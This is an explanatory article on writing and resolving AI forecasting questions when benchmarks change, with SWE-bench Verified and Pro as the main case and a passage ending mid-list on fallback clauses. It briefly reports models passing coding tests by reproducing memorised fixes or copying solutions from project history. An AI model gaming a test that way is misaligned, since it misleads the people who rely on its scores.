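# Writing and resolving AI milestone questions when benchmarks change or are replaced

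## What goes wrong when a benchmark changes under a forecast

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be science questions, mathematics problems, software bugs or video games, and the score is usually the percentage a system gets right. Because scores are public and precise, forecasters often use them to state their expectations about AI. A milestone question is about whether or when AI systems will reach a stated level of performance, such as "Will any system score 90% on this benchmark by the end of 2027?" Forecasters answer with a probability. When the date comes, the people who run the forecasting project decide the answer using written rules, called resolution criteria, and score each forecast against the outcome.

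This works as long as the benchmark stays as it was when someone wrote the question. Many benchmarks become saturated before the question resolves, meaning the best AI systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. On a podcast by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the host said most benchmarks stay useful for a few months, and really good ones for a year or two. His guest Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, was less pessimistic, citing GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from the end of 2023 that took about two years to saturate. Even at that pace, a benchmark may well saturate before a question with several years to run resolves.

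A score also depends on the harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and limits its attempts. Two testers using different harnesses can publish different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

### The problem as Lagerros and Goldhaber put it

Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber described this difficulty in 2019 while working on a project to build shared tools for AI forecasting. They found it hard to write questions about similarity, meaning whether results on one benchmark can be compared with results on another. For example, they asked whether results from agents trained on a new version of the video game Dota could be compared with those of OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for Dota 2. A question that measures progress by a single benchmark is at risk if the research community switches to a different one. Lagerros and Goldhaber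 did not want forecasters to spend their effort predicting that switch when the speed of progress itself was the more important uncertainty. They did not object to forecasts of which benchmarks would be prominent, as long as a separate question made that intent clear. For everything else, they wanted a sufficiently formal way to compare algorithms across benchmarks.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that some system could reach the required score by the deadline, but sees only a 60% chance that anyone will still be publishing results if so. Because the question as written requires a published result, the correct forecast is 54%. A policymaker who reads "54%" cannot tell that the forecaster expects rapid progress and mainly doubts whether anyone will still be publishing results.

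### Five kinds of change

Researchers drop, replace, correct and rescale benchmarks, and run them under new harnesses. Each of these changes causes a different problem for the example question about a score of 90% by the end of 2027.

When testers drop a benchmark, the tasks still exist but new scores stop appearing. If the best published score is 84% at that point, a system may become capable of 90% the following spring without anyone testing it. A resolver who relies on published results will then have to answer "No" to the question of whether any system has reached 90%, and the forecasters who predicted that testers would lose interest will do best.

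A successor benchmark is a new benchmark or version that takes over the role of an old one, often with a similar name and harder tasks. If the resolver applies the 90% threshold to the successor, the milestone becomes harder to reach, even though nobody decided to make it harder. If the resolver keeps using the old benchmark, the answer depends on scores that fewer and fewer people produce.

A correction changes a benchmark's tasks but keeps its name. If 15 of a benchmark's 100 problems have wrong answer keys, a system that solves every problem correctly scores 85%, too low for a question that resolves "Yes" at 90%. Once the maintainers delete those 15 problems, the same system scores 100%, and the question resolves "Yes" because of the edit. Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2026. Rankings can change as much as scores do. In research that Stanford (2025) reported,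 DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after a benchmark revision.

Rescaling changes how systems' answers are converted into a score, but not the answers themselves. It matters most for composite indexes, which combine several benchmarks into one figure, such as the index maintained by the firm Artificial Analysis. A threshold of 90 points on one edition of an index represents a different level of performance on the next, so a system can move above or below it as soon as the new edition is released.

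Finally, the harness can change while the tasks and scoring stay the same. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* puts the effect of switching harness on one programming benchmark at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games for AI systems, the test's makers published two very different scores for one model on the same day, one for each harness. "Any system" in the example question could therefore mean any model under one standard harness or any model with the best harness anyone can build for it. A system will generally reach 90% sooner under the second reading.

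### SWE-bench from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming, went through nearly all of this in three years. Jimenez and colleagues released the original in 2023, using problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss its faults. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem pairs an issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change the project's programmers made in response. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before that change, and has to write its own fix. The grader then runs tests that the model cannot see, including some that fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and others that already pass and should keep passing. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

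Programmers had written these tests to check one particular change, so the tests were unreliable for grading other solutions. Some correct fixes failed because they differed from the original in an unimportant detail, and some issue descriptions omitted details that the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. It published these that August as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on the subset soon became standard in announcements of new models.

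Most of the 500 problems were small repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) noted that the annotators had judged that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and a further 52% less than an hour. Brand and Denain also looked for faults that the annotators had missed. They inspected 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five entries on the public leaderboard could solve, and found 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was faulty, which they considered relatively low.

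That estimate did not hold. The best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. It selected 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in at least 59.4% of them. The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that required details of the original fix. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue text never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the issue text did not describe. One of these came from a code change that fixed three separate issues, and the tests covered all three although the model was given the text of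 only one.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model kept failing, where faults of this kind are most likely. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gave 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. Even 16% is well above Brand and Denain's upper figure, and it is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. Neither review was designed to catch the opposite fault, a test so lax that wrong solutions pass it.

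OpenAI's second complaint was contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the data on which developers train their models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some original fixes or issue texts from memory. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, a hidden test required a parameter that the issue text did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later release of the software. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended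 SWE-bench Pro in the meantime.

The company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to address these weaknesses. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes larger and more varied projects, human-written requirements for each solution, and code chosen because its licences would make commercial developers reluctant to train on it. The best models scored about 23% on its public set when they scored above 70% on Verified. If a forecasting question had switched from Verified to Pro at that point, the best score would have fallen by more than 45 points with no change in any model. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also adopted Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses one harness, chosen by CAIS, for every model, so its scores may differ from those that developers announce.

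In July 2026, five months after making its recommendation, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then examined them. In one, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and the count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

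If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 72.6%; on the engineers' count it would score 65.9%. The best system scored 80.3%, so it must have gained at least 7.7 points from broken tasks by the first count and at least 14.4 by the second. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete fixes. On the others, the system may have guessed or memorized an unstated requirement. OpenAI published its finding without labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Without those labels, nobody outside the company can work out how much each explanation contributed, and forecasters cannot recompute old scores on the sound tasks alone.

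The independent testing company Vals AI kept running SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI stopped using it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows Claude Opus 5 in first place on 1 September 2026 with 97.0%. Vals AI then archived the benchmark as saturated. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, carried the label "Flawed" by that September, although Epoch AI had continued to maintain its version of the test. In February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, it overhauled the harness, the test environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. The page's main chart now leaves out results from before the overhaul.

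### Rising scores and missing scores

In this history, scores rose and people stopped reporting them for separate reasons. A forecaster who assumes that everyone moved on because models had improved until the test was too easy will misjudge both.

The rise in scores may reflect better programming ability, but there are at least three other possible explanations. Models may have seen more of the problems in training (contamination), testers may have built better harnesses, or someone may have repaired the tests. Better harnesses don't explain the whole rise, because on Vals AI's table GPT-5 scores 69.0%, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.2% under the same simple harness. The harness still affects a given model's score, since GPT-5.5 scores only 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex. Contamination is harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% means it failed 15 of 500 problems. If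 the roughly 82 faulty problems were still in the set as OpenAI found them, the model passed at least 67 of them, including many that OpenAI's engineers had thought extremely difficult or impossible. The score alone can't show whether it remembered the fixes or knew the projects' conventions well enough to guess what the tests required.

The best independent check comes from the software's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept solutions that the automatic grader had passed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they reviewed 296 contributions from five models and would have rejected about half of those that passed. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects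 had actually adopted. After an adjustment for that, their acceptance rate for the models' solutions was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. It also improved more slowly, by some 9.6 points a year, although METR considers the trend less certain than the gap. The sample is small and predates the highest scores, but it suggests that models did become better at the work, and that the benchmark exaggerated how good they were and probably how fast they improved.

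Organisations stopped publishing scores for different reasons. OpenAI stopped when the best score was 80.9%, citing faulty tests and contamination. Vals AI stopped when the best score was 97.0%, citing saturation. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Decoder also raised the possibility of a commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can flatter a company's rivals, but offered no evidence that this had influenced OpenAI. Doubts about a test did not always stop companies from publishing scores. Ganhotra records that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to publish SWE-bench Pro scores in 2026 with notes that warned of memorisation.

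The end of reporting therefore gave almost no information about whether models could score higher. In autumn 2026, a resolver checking whether any system had scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified would have answered "No" from OpenAI's February post alone, where the best score was 80.9%, but "Yes" after looking at Vals AI's table. A forecaster who had bet on "No" in February because the leading developers were losing interest in the test would have been wrong about the score, even though they were right about OpenAI.

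## Deciding whether the question is about progress or about which benchmarks are used

Before writing a milestone question, the writer has to decide whether it is about progress, meaning what AI systems can do regardless of who tests them, or prominence, meaning which benchmarks researchers and developers use and report. Progress and prominence can move in opposite directions on the same test. In 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified kept rising after OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on it.

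Both kinds of question are worth asking. A regulator who plans to cite a benchmark in a rule, or a foundation deciding whether to pay to maintain one, needs to know whether developers will still report results on it in two years. Someone estimating when AI will be able to do a programmer's work needs to know about progress. An author who wants both answers should write two questions.

### Three examples from 2019

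Lagerros and Goldhaber collected questions that looked like progress questions but depended mostly on whether anybody would take an interest.

One question was when a program with no hand-written knowledge of the game would play Angry Birds better than people do. The player launches birds at stacks of blocks and must predict how the blocks will fall to play well, so the game is an interesting test of whether AI can reason about physical objects. Researchers held a yearly contest for programs that play it, but few people were working on the problem and performance had declined. A forecaster would therefore have done best to estimate the chance that somebody with enough money and skill would take up the game, rather than think about the physics.

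In Lagerros and Goldhaber's Othello example, a forecaster understands where the technology is going but still loses points. Suppose that in 2000 someone predicts that by 2020 a program will play the board game at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. In 2019, they thought the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by self-play, would very plausibly manage it. But they wrote that nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello player, so the prediction would count as wrong.

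The third example was a question about how sample-efficient the best Dota 2 agent would be in 2020. A system is more sample-efficient if it needs less practice to reach a given skill. After OpenAI Five, the answer depended largely on whether OpenAI would build another agent. A forecaster could answer well by studying OpenAI's plans, without any view on how quickly machines were becoming more sample-efficient.

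### Dafoe's test of an accurate indicator

Allan Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a test that catches this fault. Let E be the important event, or its near occurrence, and let Y be the event that makes the question resolve "Yes". A question is an accurate indicator if

P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1.

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand condition is that the question almost always resolves "No" when the important event has not happened. It fails if people can reach the target by a trick. The right-hand condition is that the question almost always resolves "Yes" when the event has happened. It fails if the answer also depends on something irrelevant, such as, in Dafoe's example, whether researchers happen to give a target symbolic importance.

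In the Othello case, E is that the methods available by 2020 are good enough to produce a superhuman player from self-play, and Y is that somebody demonstrates one by then. If the methods are not good enough, nobody can demonstrate one, so P(not Y | not E) is close to 1. If they are good enough, somebody still has to want to do it. If the chance of that is, say, 20%, then P(Y | E) is 0.2 and the question fails.

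The failure weakens only a "No" answer. A "Yes" would establish E, but someone who gave E a 50% chance beforehand should still give it about 44% after a "No". SWE-bench Pro has the opposite weakness, because its best system must have gained several points from broken tasks. A question based on a benchmark like that can resolve "Yes" before any system has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

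### Splitting the forecast into two parts

Multiplying two probabilities gave the earlier forecast of 54% for a published score. In general:

P(reported score by date) = P(capable by date) × P(tested and published by date | capable).

"Capable" here means that some existing system would reach the required score if tested. The equation assumes that nobody reports the score unless a system is capable of it. For a benchmark with contaminated or broken tasks, a forecaster should add the chance of a misleading "Yes", which is P(not capable) × P(reported | not capable).

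Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both answer 36%. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that a system will be capable by the deadline, but only a 40% chance that someone will then test it and publish the result. Ben puts those chances at 45% and 80%.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Some system is capable by the date | 90% | 45% |
| Someone tests it and publishes, if it is capable | 40% | 80% |
| Forecast for the question as written | 36% | 36% |
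| Forecast if publication becomes 95% likely | 86% | 43% |
| Belief that a system is capable, after a "No" | 84% | 14% |

A forecasting platform would give Ana and Ben the same score whatever happened, even though Ana thinks the ability is twice as likely as Ben does. If an independent laboratory promised to test every new model and publish the results, raising the chance of publication to 95%, her forecast would rise to 86% and his to only 43%.

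They would also interpret a "No" differently. Ana would attribute it to a lack of testing and still be 84% sure that a capable system existed. (She gave a 54% chance to a capable system without a published score and a 64% chance to "No" overall, and 0.54 ÷ 0.64 is about 0.84.) Ben would take it as strong evidence that the ability had not arrived, and would lower his probability that a capable system existed to 14%.

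The chance that a score is published depends on whether someone runs the test and whether they then disclose the result. When no score appears, outsiders often can't tell which step didn't happen. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, whose developers report no score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The public record doesn't show whether nobody ran the test or somebody ran it and kept the result private.

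### Asking what is feasible

A question author can avoid depending on published results by asking what a system would achieve if someone ran the test. Lagerros and Goldhaber rewrote the Othello question in this counterfactual form. They asked whether, if someone ran the experiment with 2020 technology and within stated resource limits, one could be more than 95% confident that it would produce a superhuman player that learnt only from self-play.

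The research group AI Impacts takes a similar approach in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. One part asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible. Each respondent saw four tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs "could implement it in less than a ...". The survey told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

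This definition fixes all three of the 2019 examples. The Othello question becomes one about self-play, and the Angry Birds question becomes one about physics. For sample efficiency, the survey includes the task of beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, which does not depend on OpenAI's plans for Dota.

This definition works less well for benchmark scores, mainly because they can rise a lot in the year it allows. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in only eight months, so with hindsight 80% was already "feasible" when the best system scored 23%. A question meant to date when an ability arrives could therefore resolve up to a year before any system had it. The definition also doesn't specify how much a lab may spend, or whether the year may include inventing a new method or only applying known ones.

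For a benchmark, it is better to ask about systems that exist by the question's deadline. One possible wording is "Would any model available to the public on 31 December 2027 score at least 90% on this version of the benchmark, with this harness and at most this much spending per task?" The answer still doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the test, but work that a lab has yet to do does not count.

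Respondents may also overlook an instruction to ignore adoption. The same survey asked about two similar milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" meant the same for every occupation. Both definitions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor only by 2116.

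Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. One of their guesses is that some respondents thought full automation required employers to adopt the machines. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation version first asked them about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The gap is a good reason to put feasibility into the main sentence of a question and to include an example of something feasible that nobody has done, even though it doesn't prove that people ignored the instruction.

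#### Can anyone observe feasibility?

Forecasting projects have to score their forecasters, but a counterfactual has no outcome to score them against. Nuño Sempere describes this problem for forecasts of risk in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*: if a high forecast leads people to take precautions, nobody can later resolve a question about what would have happened without them. The same problem arises when a question depends on an Othello player that nobody builds. AI Impacts can avoid it because a survey does not need a correct answer. Grace and colleagues carried over all the tasks from their 2016 survey, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved them.

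How serious this is depends on what is missing. If the benchmark still exists and the model is still available, only a test run is missing. Anyone with access and a budget can run the test, as Vals AI did for SWE-bench Verified, and so answer the counterfactual question.

If nobody has built the system, the evidence is indirect, and an expert panel may have to judge what would have happened if someone had. Lagerros and Goldhaber's requirement of 95% confidence then makes "No" more likely, because experts who think success 85% likely would still have to answer "No". Forecasters would have to predict both what AI can do and how convincing the evidence will be.

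The objection is therefore strong for systems that nobody has built, but weak for most benchmark questions, where running the benchmark will settle the matter. Even for Othello, a panel that occasionally misjudges seems better than a rule that gives the wrong answer whenever people lose interest. If the benchmark is sound, a demonstrated success also settles the question, so a panel is needed only when no such result exists.

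### Writing a prominence question

An author who does want to know which benchmarks people will use should ask about reporting directly and leave the scores out. For example:

"Of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, how many will report a GPQA Diamond score when they announce their first flagship model of 2027?"

The answer is a whole number from 0 to 5, and it is the same whether the reported scores are 60% or 99%. The author still has to settle several details:

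- A flagship is the model that the developer presents as its most capable general-purpose model at release. Smaller and cheaper versions do not count.
- The resolver reads the main announcement, including its tables and footnotes, but not the longer technical documents that come with it.
- The score must be for the developer's own new model, on GPQA Diamond itself and not on a translation or a successor.
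- If one of the five releases no flagship in 2027, a reserve developer named in advance, such as Alibaba, takes its place.

Without the rule about a reserve, a delayed release would count as a decision not to report, and forecasters would again be predicting something other than what the question is about.

Researchers who study benchmark use have had to make similar choices. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks in 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. They used announcements but not technical documentation, and counted different sizes of one model as a single release for their analysis. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes its list from the main results tables of five developers' release reports and keeps only the benchmarks that at least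 two of them cite.

The two studies also treat benchmark names differently. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose yearly exams serve as AI tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* groups the years into one family, while Baack and colleagues rank AIME 2025 first in popularity and AIME 2024 fifth. In a year when developers move from one exam to the next, a question about whether they will report "AIME" could resolve either way, depending on whether the exams count as one benchmark.

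The choice of developers also matters. In Baack and colleagues' ranking, GPQA Diamond comes first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is first among Chinese developers and sixth among Western ones. Replacing two of the five developers in the example could change the answer even if nothing in the industry changed.

### How benchmark use has shifted

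Forecasters can base their answers to such a question on several studies of how benchmark use changes. The older studies show researchers focusing on a few tests. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets machine-learning researchers used from 2015 to 2020, across 43,140 papers according to Koch's 2023 summary. It reported that research had become concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, except in language research, where more new datasets were made for particular tasks.

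In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied 3,765 vision and language benchmarks using Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of benchmark results. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and the top 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. Someone who picked a benchmark at random in those years and asked about its score several years later would quite often have found no later results.

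Ott and colleagues also explain that a flat record of best scores is hard to interpret because techniques may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest, or scores may have reached the highest level the test allows. Loss of interest concerns the benchmark's prominence, but a chart of scores looks much the same in all three cases. A flat record can also end abruptly, since 241 of the 1,079 score histories that Ott and colleagues sorted by shape most resembled a long standstill followed by a sudden jump.

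By 2025 developers' announcements had become the main place where people compared leading models, but the benchmarks in them varied widely. Of the 231 benchmarks Baack and colleagues counted, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common in 24.5%. If those rates held for the five developers in the example, a forecaster would expect about two of them to report even the most common benchmark. This estimate is only a starting point, because the study covers a single year and includes many models that were not flagships.

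Of the benchmarks that developers used in 2025, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years. If that pattern continues, most of the benchmarks in late-2029 announcements do not exist yet. Anyone writing a three-year question today should expect developers to prefer other tests by the time it resolves.

Some old tests are still used. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, for seven of eleven commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Baack and colleagues rank it only 35th among benchmarks used for closed models, those whose developers keep the model itself private. The two counts cover different periods and samples, and they may also differ in which documents they include or whether they count a translated version as MMLU. A question that doesn't specify these points could resolve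 differently depending on which count the resolver consults.

Age and saturation make a test less useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were more often so. Known errors seem to matter less to developers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Baack and colleagues note that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after that report. Mentions of a new and fashionable test would have grown during the year anyway, so the criticism may have slowed its use even though it did not end it.

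Whether developers report a benchmark also depends on what it measures. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on tests of ability, but results on safety and fairness remain sparse. According to the trade publication AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in Stanford's table with results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. Developers' announcements are therefore a poor source for a question about a safety score.

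### Selective reporting

Developers usually know their scores before deciding which to publish, so the missing scores are unlikely to be a random sample. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. When this happens, no single system has all the published scores, so a question that requires one system to pass two tests could wrongly resolve "Yes".

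Choosing among honest results can mislead just as badly. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a neighbouring field, where statistical methods and neural networks predict future values of figures such as sales or traffic. They ran 13 methods on 13 datasets, ranked the methods by the size of their errors, and then looked for small groups of datasets on which each method would rank well.

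By choosing which four datasets to report, about as many as most studies in the field use, Roque and colleagues could make 46% of the methods (six of 13) look the best and put 77% (ten) in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The experiment shows how much a researcher's choice of datasets can affect the ranking, but not that researchers have exploited this on purpose. Roque and colleagues also count an accidental choice of unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking.

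Selective reporting also makes it misleading to condition a question on a score being published. An author might ask, "If one of these developers publishes a score, will it be at least 90%?" and cancel the question if none does, so that forecasters don't have to predict whether anyone publishes. But suppose, like Ben, that the chance of a system capable of 90% is 45%, and that developers publish with a probability of 80% if they have such a system and 30% if they don't. The chance that a score is published is then 52.5%, and the chance that a score of at least 90% is published is 36%. The correct forecast for the conditional question is 36/52.5, or about 69%, well above the 45% chance that the ability exists.

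Selective reporting can also bias published scores downward. Once every leading model passes 90% on a test, developers may stop reporting their scores because the test no longer sets their models apart, and the scores that still appear may come from weaker models. A forecaster therefore can't correct for selective reporting with one fixed adjustment.

Independent testers reduce the problem if they decide which models to run before seeing any results and publish whatever they find. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 101,955 reported results, found that 15.1% of reporting on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, comes only from developers. The share is 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The collection leans towards English-language tests and the largest models, so these shares may be higher elsewhere. For many well-known benchmarks,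 though, a question author can name an outside tester as the source instead of relying on a company's decision to publish.

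## Choosing the benchmark and writing the resolution criteria

A progress question needs a benchmark that somebody can still run at the deadline, so the tasks, the grading program and the harness must all still be usable then. The question writer should choose the benchmark before setting a threshold, because the right threshold depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

### Picking a benchmark that will last

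Public benchmarks with numbered releases are the easiest to preserve. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release of the programming test LiveCodeBench as of July 2026 was `release_v6`, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A question writer can save that release and its grader on the day the question opens, and anyone with the copy can run the test years later.

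Other benchmarks change all the time. *LiveCodeBench Pro* describes a harder test that takes its problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones to limit contamination, so the name refers to a different set of problems each year. Inspect Evals, a library of runnable tests that the UK government hosts, includes *LiveCodeBench-Pro*, which lets testers select problems by quarter, such as October to December 2024, and by difficulty. A question about this benchmark should specify both. When the test came out, the best model without external tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

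Archived public tasks are exposed to contamination. A private test set reduces this risk, but only the organisation that holds it can run it. Before opening a question on a private test, the question's author should ask the holder whether it will keep testing new models until the deadline and who is paying for that. The author may also want to ask the holder to leave a sealed copy with a second organisation in case the holder closes.

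The author also needs an estimate of how many tasks are faulty, preferably from people who checked a random sample. An audit of selected tasks, like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, gives only a minimum number of faulty tasks for the whole set.

Few benchmarks have archived tasks, a private test set, a funded maintainer and a known error rate. If the question writer has to compromise, the ability to run the test matters most, because nobody can get a new score once the test is lost. The writer can still allow for known errors when setting the threshold, and the resolver can discount a contaminated score.

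### Setting the threshold below the ceiling

Suppose that 8% of a benchmark's tasks are unsolvable, because their answer keys are wrong or their tests require details that the task never mentions. A system that solves everything else scores 92%. A question with a threshold of 95% will then resolve "No" however good AI becomes. If a share u of the tasks is faulty, the ceiling is 1 − u, and an author who wants systems to solve a share r of the sound tasks should set the threshold at

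T = r × (1 − u).

To require 90% of the sound tasks when 8% are faulty, the threshold should be 0.90 × 0.92, or about 83%.

The 8% is an estimate. If reviewers checked a random 100 tasks and found eight faulty, the true share could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. At 15% the ceiling would be 85%, so a model could still reach a threshold of 83% but not one of 88%.

Lowering the threshold can make it too easy to reach, because systems sometimes pass faulty tasks by luck, from memory or because the grader is lax. If a system passes half of the faulty 8%, it gains four percentage points and needs to solve only about 86% of the sound tasks to reach 83%. When reviewers have identified every faulty task, it is better to exclude those tasks and require 90% of the rest.

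A threshold just under the ceiling can also mislead, since the last few tasks may be hard for unimportant reasons. Lagerros and Goldhaber gave the example that the date when machines could do 100% of jobs might be very different from the date for 99.999%, because machines might still be unable to do some odd job such as "underwater basket weaving". Conversely, a high score can mean less than it seems to. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that a speech recognition system may come within a few percentage points of human performance and still be unable to understand speech in arbitrary contexts.

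If the author can't tell which threshold will be uncertain, several thresholds are better than one. On Manifold, a site where users bet on questions, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* divides the possible scores into six ranges. Its author had already replaced an earlier set because AI had done better than expected.

### What to fix in writing

Once the benchmark and threshold are settled, the author has to state the conditions under which a score counts.

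- The version should be a release number, with the location of an archived copy. Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* refers to "the FrontierMath benchmark". Since Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in 2026, a resolver with only that phrase to go on would have to choose between the original and the correction.
- The task subset needs its own line. LiveCodeBench's public code uses a reduced collection by default, so two testers can run the same release on different material. A question listed on Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* avoids this problem by asking about "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", which remain the same seven if the makers of that test add more.
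- For the harness, the author can name one release or allow any harness, but has to choose.
- The number of attempts can decide the answer. Suppose a model always solves 88 of 100 tasks, always fails eight, and has an even chance on the other four. It has a 31% chance of scoring at least 91% in one run, but an 85% chance of doing so at least once in five.
- The list of permitted tools should say whether the model may use the internet, where it might find the answers to a public benchmark.
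- A spending limit should apply to each task and say whose prices count. Otherwise a tester could pay for thousands of parallel attempts and submit the best.
- The author should name who may report the score. Manifold's market on the best FrontierMath score for 2025 uses the organisation AI Digest as its only source. It also has a rule for a score exactly on the boundary between two ranges, which goes to the higher one.
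- The date could be the day the developer released the model, the day someone tested it or the day the score appeared. A model can come out in December and get its first independent score in March.

A question's title has to agree with its resolution criteria. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* requires a score of 85% on the private test set of a puzzle benchmark, even if the organisers change the requirements for their prize. This protects forecasters from changes to the threshold. But if the organisers had raised the requirement to 90% and a system had scored 87%, the market would have resolved "Yes" even though nobody had claimed the prize named in its title.

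### A fallback clause and its loopholes

Careful wording can't keep a benchmark in use, so a question also needs a fallback clause that says what happens if no usable score appears. Lagerros and Goldhaber included one in a question from their 2019 collection of 76 questions about AI. It asked whether, by 2021, a neural model would reach at least 70% on a high-school mathematics exam, and took its tasks from a paper by DeepMind. It would resolve "Yes" if any of these happened:

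- There was a credible report of a neural model scoring at least 70% on the tasks in the paper.
- A panel of experts judged it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
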